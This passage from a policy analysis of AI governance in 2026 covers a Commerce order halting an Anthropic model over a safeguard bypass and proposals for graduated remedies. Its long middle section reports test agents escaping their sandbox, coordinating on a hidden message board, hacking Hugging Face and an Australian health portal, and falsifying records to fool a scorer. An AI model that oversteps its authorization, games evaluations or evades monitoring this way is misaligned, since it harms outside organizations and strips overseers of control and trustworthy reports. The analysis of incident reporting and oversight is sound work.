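They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology. At a hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer may be sufficient for the rule on military intelligence, but it does not address their question, which was about the emerging-technology provision in Lutnick's letter.

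**The shutdown also hurt defenders and allies.** The Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies' cyber capabilities suffered. Attackers could still use any other model, including the ones that had reproduced Amazon's results. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the order made the United States slightly less safe while it lasted.

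Foreign competitors quickly used the order to promote their own models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model that it promoted as free of borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to American policy. The order may explain the marketing, but the models must already have been in development. The longer-term effect could be more serious if foreign hospitals or banks decide that they can't depend on a service that the US government may shut off at short notice.

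**Many people suspected a political motive.** Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and said the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat.

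There is some evidence against that suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic failed. Two weeks later the White House also put pressure on OpenAI by asking it to limit GPT-5.6, though this was a request, not an order with penalties like the one Anthropic received. Commerce also lifted the controls fairly quickly. The letter gave no reasons, so it could have come from an honest official or a vindictive one, and a written explanation would have helped people tell which.

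### Amodei's proposal and graduated remedies

On 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying the government should have the legal power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and he wanted Trump's executive order to go further by requiring tests.

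Anthropic's accompanying proposal, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. It would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. An independent evaluator would review each company's work on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and increase for repeat violations.

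Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of protecting its lead or using fear as marketing. The size thresholds partly address the first charge because they exempt small developers, though a fast-growing rival could soon exceed them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a process it could influence, but its objection to the June order is consistent with the proposal because it had asked for outside assessment before the government acted, and the government sent its letter without one.

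Rasser proposes a review agency, built on CAISI, that would match the remedy to the danger. Officials would then have more choices than leaving a model alone or switching it off.

| What the agency finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
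| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding belonged in the first row, and the company would have repaired the classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale. Sacks's account would put it in the third or fourth row. The plan therefore depends on someone establishing the facts quickly. Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review, then a temporary order if necessary, with a written decision within 30 days.

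A dangerous model could do harm during those 72 hours. Congress could let officials suspend a model during the review, as long as the suspension ended automatically unless the agency confirmed the danger. Under that rule, the government could have acted quickly on 12 June, and Fable 5 would have been restored by the following Monday or Tuesday if the finding was minor.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to make officials justify emergency orders with a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the relevant committees within 48 hours. Orders would end after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. In June, the written finding would have made the biggest difference, while the 30-day limit would have made none because the order ended after 18 days. The "broad, ongoing harm" standard may be too strict, because officials would have to wait until a model was already causing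 harm. A standard based on likely and severe harm would fit a preventive power better.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's examples would score low on the first measure because weaker models could reproduce them. The scale could help officials compare findings, but the companies it would apply to should not set its thresholds alone.

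### What earlier testing could have settled

The government already had some knowledge of Fable 5 when it issued the order. Anthropic says that it had worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and was "not based on a phone call" in substance. Kessler also said that CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department that assessed models.

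Nobody has published what CAISI concluded on 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards by the end of the month and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so when Lutnick signed the letter, he overruled or ignored his own experts; if not, he acted before they had finished. Either way, pre-release testing had not given the government a reliable way to check a specific claim before acting on it.

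With better preparation, CAISI could have resolved much of the technical dispute in a few days. It could have kept a set of hacking tasks with results for every leading model, then run Amazon's method on the same tasks. That would have shown whether the bypass gave users anything new and whether it worked on harder problems. But CAISI has only about 30 staff, and Rasser estimates its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, so it would need more people to do this at short notice.

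Officials could have prevented some of the damage by asking Anthropic beforehand whether it could identify foreign users. They would have learned that the order would cut off Americans as well, and could then have written a different order or openly defended a full shutdown. They could also have exempted the company's foreign engineers from the start instead of two weeks later.

Testing could not have settled how much risk officials should accept, or removed the suspicion created by the Pentagon dispute. Companies could also become less willing to share test results if the government uses them to justify orders. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. That may persuade a company to submit its model, but it is also a reason to show officials as little as possible after joining. The Atlantic Council suggests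 that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer, so that a developer cannot avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

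## The July 2026 agent attack on Hugging Face and the evidence on loss of control

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI had told these agents to attack software inside a closed test environment, but nobody had told them to attack another company. In 2024, Harris and colleagues acknowledged that the case for loss of control rested on theory. People who make that case can now cite a real attack and several smaller incidents at OpenAI and other developers.

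### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, found a place inside OpenAI's systems to leave one another messages, and then reached the internet.

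Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that week after government testing.

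The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Many had already worked out the answer they had to submit, but their reasoning logs show that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face, which might have shown them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer was obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

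OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can hide the answers to a test, but an agent that tries to deceive the scorer might do so in any test, including a safety test. The reviewers found falsified records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied. All the cases they found were small trials, and judging from the logs, the agents appear to have meant to fool the automated scorer and not to have been thinking about human readers.

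Some agents refused to take part. Others noted in their logs that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

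The outside review has limits. OpenAI did not pay the reviewers and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers spent six days on its premises and could not run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are fairly well supported because they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the motive is less certain because it depends more on the logs and on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

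Developers other than OpenAI have had such cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
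|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents taking the ExploitGym test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
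| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts that system down | Its incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not whose model it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
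| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the Medicare breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at the Australian agency | Agency staff, who read the email the next day |
| About 19 September | Word reaches the Australian prime minister's office | Senior officials |
| 23 September | The prime minister announces the breach | The public |

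OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. The leaders handling that incident did not realize the message board was important, although colleagues had seen one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized these missed signals, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that some should have led to an earlier response.

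The outside reviewers could not determine why that happened. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues worked almost entirely with data from 7 July onward. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

Hugging Face responded to the attack for several days without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that it could not identify the attacker's model. It first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had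 reached OpenAI's data.

### The delay in Australia

The Medicare agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI, not taking a hacking test, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked the portal of another, Services Australia, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

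Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agency checked the mailbox only once a day and that the mailbox attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff got to it on Friday afternoon and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

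The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government appears to have noticed it. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send its email, and the Australian government took another nine to tell the prime minister's office.

A rule requiring developers to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward by at least 26 days. A duty officer assigned to receive such notices could have saved most of the last nine days of the delay. But neither measure would have shortened the 55 days before discovery, the largest part of the delay. To shorten that period, developers would need to monitor their agents more closely and governments would need to monitor their own systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's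 inquiry is also examining why its systems missed the breach.

### Compulsory incident notices

The argument for compulsory notices is that the people an agent harms, and the officials who might help them, usually can't tell where an attack came from, while the developer can check its logs. Hugging Face and Services Australia both learned from OpenAI who had attacked them. A developer also has reasons to delay giving notice, since it may not yet be sure of the facts and will probably face criticism when it does.

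The effect of a reporting duty depends on what triggers it. A rule limited to confirmed harm to outsiders would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it linked its agents to the attack. A rule that also covered agents escaping their test environments would have required a notice in late May, about six weeks before the attack. An official who received it could have asked whether OpenAI had closed the escape route before starting more tests. That official might also have missed the significance, as OpenAI's own incident leaders did in July. But someone at OpenAI would still have had to describe the problem to a person outside the team that saw it.

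Developers should not be left to decide alone which incidents they must report. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew about the hijacking but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. The wiki's owner might have considered it a security incident. A written rule could require developers to report whenever an agent uses someone else's system without permission, even if it steals nothing.

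OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out the company's own rules for investigating and disclosing such behavior. The six reports released with it did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", where the company intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone to a "Large Investigation" track. Investigating such cases carefully makes sense, but this system sets no fixed deadline for the incidents most important to outsiders, and OpenAI still decides which cases the public hears about. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to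 the US government.

One objection to a compulsory duty is that early notices may be wrong. When OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement, it described agents intent on finding solutions to the test, and the emphasis on the scorer came five weeks later. The rule could first require simple facts, such as which system an agent entered and whether it is still there, and leave causes to a later report. Another objection is that publicity can help attackers if the flaw is still unfixed, but the developer can tell the victim and a government office in confidence before it tells the public.

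Too many trivial notices would be a bigger problem. Services Australia took more than a day to notice one email in a mailbox full of unreliable tips, and an agency that received hundreds of minor reports a week could easily miss a serious one. Developers could sort notices by severity, phoning the agency about any intrusion still in progress and sending a monthly summary of incidents that stayed inside the company.

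A strict duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a voluntary review of past agent runs. If every discovery brought a fine, a company would have less reason to search its records. Legislators could reduce that risk by punishing late reporting more heavily than the incident itself, and by requiring developers to keep and search their logs.

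The recipient needs to be a named office with staff on duty, like the hotline that Wasil and colleagues proposed. In the Medicare case, the developer was American and the victim was the Australian government. If the law had required OpenAI to tell only the US government, Australia would have depended on American officials to pass the message on. Developers should therefore have to notify the victim as well as their own government.

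### A present threat or a security failure

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and people who see a present threat have good reason to agree. The agents broke into a real company, cooperated without being told to, and often continued after noting in their own logs that they had no permission. The behavior also appeared in several settings. In May, an agent that could not find a file during a training run used a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed online. The Medicare agent was answering a question about health spending.

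People who see the attack mainly as a security failure can point to the conditions in which it happened. OpenAI described it as an "outlier scenario", with impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their instructions. OpenAI had also turned its safeguards off. It later estimated that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than a hundredfold. If its existing monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

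*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasizes the warnings OpenAI missed. The security company Elastic called the path through Hugging Face's systems "familiar" and said its products already monitor for each kind of behavior, though it was promoting those products. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

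The security explanation is convincing about how OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but less convincing as a reason to stop worrying. Anthropic used the word "misconfigured" to describe its own tests. The word fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because the agents got past working controls by finding previously unknown flaws. The companies also did not disclose everything unprompted. Hugging Face announced its own breach, Reuters revealed the wiki case, and the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach.

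The incidents don't show that developers can no longer stop their systems. The attack faded on 12 July partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI shut down the others once it understood what they were doing. The agents escaped supervision for days or weeks, a much smaller loss of control than the takeover that Harris and colleagues feared. The damage was also limited, but that was partly luck, because agents with a more destructive goal could have done far more harm with the same access.

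Both explanations can therefore be true of the same attack. The threat exists now, because agents already act outside their authorization. The best-supported remedies are currently stronger isolation, monitoring and faster escalation, none of which requires a declared emergency. IEEPA would also have been a poor fit, since the attack began inside an American company.

### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

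The most useful missing figure is how often agents act without permission in ordinary use, with their safeguards on. It can't be calculated from known incidents because nobody has published how many runs had no incident. Controlled tests can provide a rate, but only for the conditions tested. Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. That is too often to dismiss as a fluke, but the rate among paying customers could be much lower.

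The significance of OpenAI's hundredfold reduction also depends on how often agents attack without safeguards. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an unprotected agent facing an impossible task attacked other systems in one run out of 20. A hundredfold reduction would lower that to one in 2,000, and a million such runs would still produce 500 attacks. If the unprotected rate were one in a million, the same safeguards would nearly eliminate the problem.

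OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training sometimes rewarded the cheating. The security explanation would be more plausible if outsiders confirmed this and a retrained model stopped cheating when given impossible tasks. If the cheating came back in new forms after each repair, the evidence would favor the view that the problem is deeper.

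METR has called for investigations that go further than the one in August. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. The inquiry would be more credible if the developer did not choose the dates or control the wording.

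Evidence on how often targeted organizations detect an agent would also help. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, while the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI. If most organizations could detect an agent as Hugging Face did, ordinary security would do much to limit the harm. A test on volunteer organizations, using harmless targets, could measure how many can, without waiting for the next incident.

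### The developers' pauses

OpenAI stopped work on some of its models several times that summer. On 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a separate model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access to that model after limited internal use revealed failures that tests had missed, then restored some access with closer monitoring. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of that month.

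These decisions were costly, so they are better evidence of concern than a public statement. They don't show that the attack caused the concern, however, because OpenAI was also preparing Astra and was separately worried about Astra's hacking ability. Sam Altman cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models as another reason, in an interview quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt training without a government order and without waiting for its competitors. Many people had doubted that a developer would do this under commercial pressure. But the largest pauses came after agents had attacked another company, and about two months after an internal team first saw agents reaching the internet. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but let it run.

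A government with the power to order a halt would have done no better in June, because it knew even less than they did. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Regulators could require every frontier developer to adopt a similar rule and to report each time it stops a model and what it fixed before restarting.

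## The White House accord and the claim that existing powers are enough

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations. Some industry leaders were asking Washington for rules, but President Trump declined to write any. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump said the federal government could already rein in AI threats with the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national-security laws. Under his approach, the companies police themselves and the government keeps its stronger powers in reserve.

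Trump was willing to use such powers in other areas. In April he signed five determinations under the DPA to support coal, gas, petroleum and grid projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026). In August he declared a formal emergency over the electricity grid, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). He treated AI differently because of how he viewed it. *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN report carried by WSVN, noted that he had called fears about AI a "hoax" and ranked staying ahead of China above the public's concerns.

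### The expiry of the Defense Production Act

Phillips reported that the DPA, the law Trump cited, would expire in December 2026 unless Congress acted. After the midterm elections, lawmakers also had to pass a funding bill before government funding ended on 11 December and finish the annual defense bill, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Either bill could include an extension of the DPA. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed an extension.

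If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would lose its power under Title I to prioritize orders and allocate supplies, and its power under section 705 to demand information. The Act's termination clause has long exempted section 708, which covers voluntary agreements among companies. The government could therefore still help developers cooperate, but it could not use the Act to make any of them report. Export controls and IEEPA powers would survive because they don't depend on the Act.

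A long lapse seems unlikely, since the House committee voted unanimously in April to update the Act. But the administration still needs Congress to renew the Act, even though it considers new legislation unnecessary.

Renewal would not settle whether the powers work. Phillips reported that experts warned nobody had tested these Cold War tools against frontier models. That remained largely true after the disputes earlier in the year. Hegseth threatened to use Title I against Anthropic but never issued an order, and Commerce withdrew its export controls before a court could rule on them. If officials needed to stop a dangerous model, they would rely on legal theories that no judge had accepted.

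### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

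The document is one page long. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
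- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord goes further in some ways than the June order on testing models before release. The order's classified benchmark measures only cyber capability, whereas the accord also mentions biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to monitor models during training, when the danger may already exist but no customer has the product. A company that kept the first promise would have a better chance of stopping an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

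No law requires the companies to keep the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, and outsiders may be unable to compare the results.

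The structure closely resembles the rules for company accounts. Public companies in the United States also have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the law requires them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act also created a board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The AI companies have adopted much of this structure without the inspections or penalties.

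Officials have since added some dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These dates will make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the White House statement, as reported, gave no date for finishing an audit or publishing the results.

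### The order that renamed AI

Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. It can therefore apply to a spam filter, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

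The order declares no emergency and gives developers no new duties. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concluded that it changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. The order's main potential legal effect comes from a separate instruction that gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" and related changes to existing laws. If Congress adopted a new definition, that could change which systems a future reporting or testing law covers.

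### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and that David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

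The task force first met on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had adopted its charter. It has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the 120 days began at that meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027.

Much of the work concerns information. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which is supposed to develop "early warnings and systemized notifications" from developers about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement, and Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversee work on the accord.

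Officials have described these notices in firm language, warning developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That warning does not create a legal duty, and Trump did not say what authority the force would have when he announced it. Nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out. After the first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

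The position is less settled than Trump's remarks suggest. Under the reported charter, members are to consider whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. If they decide it should, they will have concluded that existing powers are not enough, at least for gathering information.

### Who can demand information

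The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead the task force and work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its purpose is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies engaged in fraud. These threats all involve misuse or theft, and a developer losing control of its own agents does not obviously fit any of them.

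The department announced no new power to demand records. Federal prosecutors can already use subpoenas and search warrants, but only to investigate suspected crimes. The FTC has broader access through its industry studies.

| Body | What it can demand | What it gets only by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing, so far as its published role shows | Early warnings and progress reports on the accord |
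| Justice Department task force | Evidence of suspected crimes, through prosecutors' existing powers | Warnings about incidents that are not suspected crimes |
| Federal Trade Commission | Records for investigations and industry studies | Routine incident notices, unless it orders companies to file them |
| Agencies testing models under the June order | Nothing under that order | Access to unreleased models |
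| Outside auditors under the accord | Whatever their contracts with the companies allow | Anything the contracts leave out |

The government's powers are therefore weakest when information would be most useful. When a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May, prosecutors may have had no crime to investigate, and the FTC would not have known to ask about it. Under the current arrangements, the government would still depend on OpenAI to volunteer the information.

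The accord might not help the victims either. Its auditors and internal teams report to the company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the owner of a hacked system, so OpenAI could have followed all four and still taken weeks to email Services Australia.

Congress may also make demands of the companies. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the companies' recent conduct. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, which could reveal a great deal about past incidents. But congressional inquiries are too slow and irregular to replace an incident hotline.

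### The calls to pace development

Some executives who signed the accord had earlier called for a slower pace. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned of losing control of AI and urged developers to pace their work on new models. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk supported him. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns.

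In the steps reported by the news agency ANI, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, but not for emergency powers. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's June proposal for a power to block dangerous models had called for new legislation. Reuters reported that OpenAI asked on 9 September for mandatory national rules, which would also require ordinary lawmaking.

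Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace, but it is less clear what legal measures, if any, they wanted. Someone can want developers to slow down without wanting the president to order them to. Anthropic had particular reason to recognize the difference between voluntary restraint and government orders after the Pentagon's threats and the June shutdown.

Developers who agreed to slow down together could face antitrust suits unless the government approved their agreement under section 708 of the DPA. In June, Trump used the Act's provisions on voluntary agreements to let munitions makers cooperate, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The administration does not appear to have offered AI developers a similar agreement. The accord does not protect them from antitrust suits because it has no legal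 force.

This would be a much milder use of the Act than an order under Title I. It would also suit Trump's preference for voluntary action, though not his preference for speed. An agreement might still hurt customers if the companies used safety as an excuse to limit competition, so officials would need to supervise it.

### Speed, cooperation and competition with China

Clayton's main argument for a light approach is that delay is also dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks repeated in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He argued that falling behind would expose the country to threats from known and unknown adversaries. Kupor said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing American development would not stop competitors because there is "no magical kill switch".

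Competition with China is a serious objection to a unilateral halt. If an American developer stops for a year and a Chinese developer does not, the same dangerous capability may come from a company over which Washington has less influence. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, because writing to an official about a breach takes hours or days and American developers would not lose their lead.

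Supporters can also argue that cooperation produces results sooner than legislation. Six of the most important companies agreed on a structure in September and accepted deadlines before the end of January, and Congress rarely works that quickly. Companies may also speak more openly to officials who are not preparing a case against them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

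Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. But those regulators have a legal right to examine banks' books, while an AI developer can end the discussion whenever it wants. The comparison therefore supports cooperation backed by inspection powers better than cooperation alone.

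Kupor seems to recognize the problem. He said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", and suggested that the government should be able to verify outside audits. To verify an audit against a company's wishes, the government would need a legal right to the auditor's evidence, which the accord does not provide. Kupor also pointed to product-liability law, which could give companies a strong financial reason to be careful but usually applies only after someone has suffered harm and can show what caused it.

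### Self-policing and the people in charge

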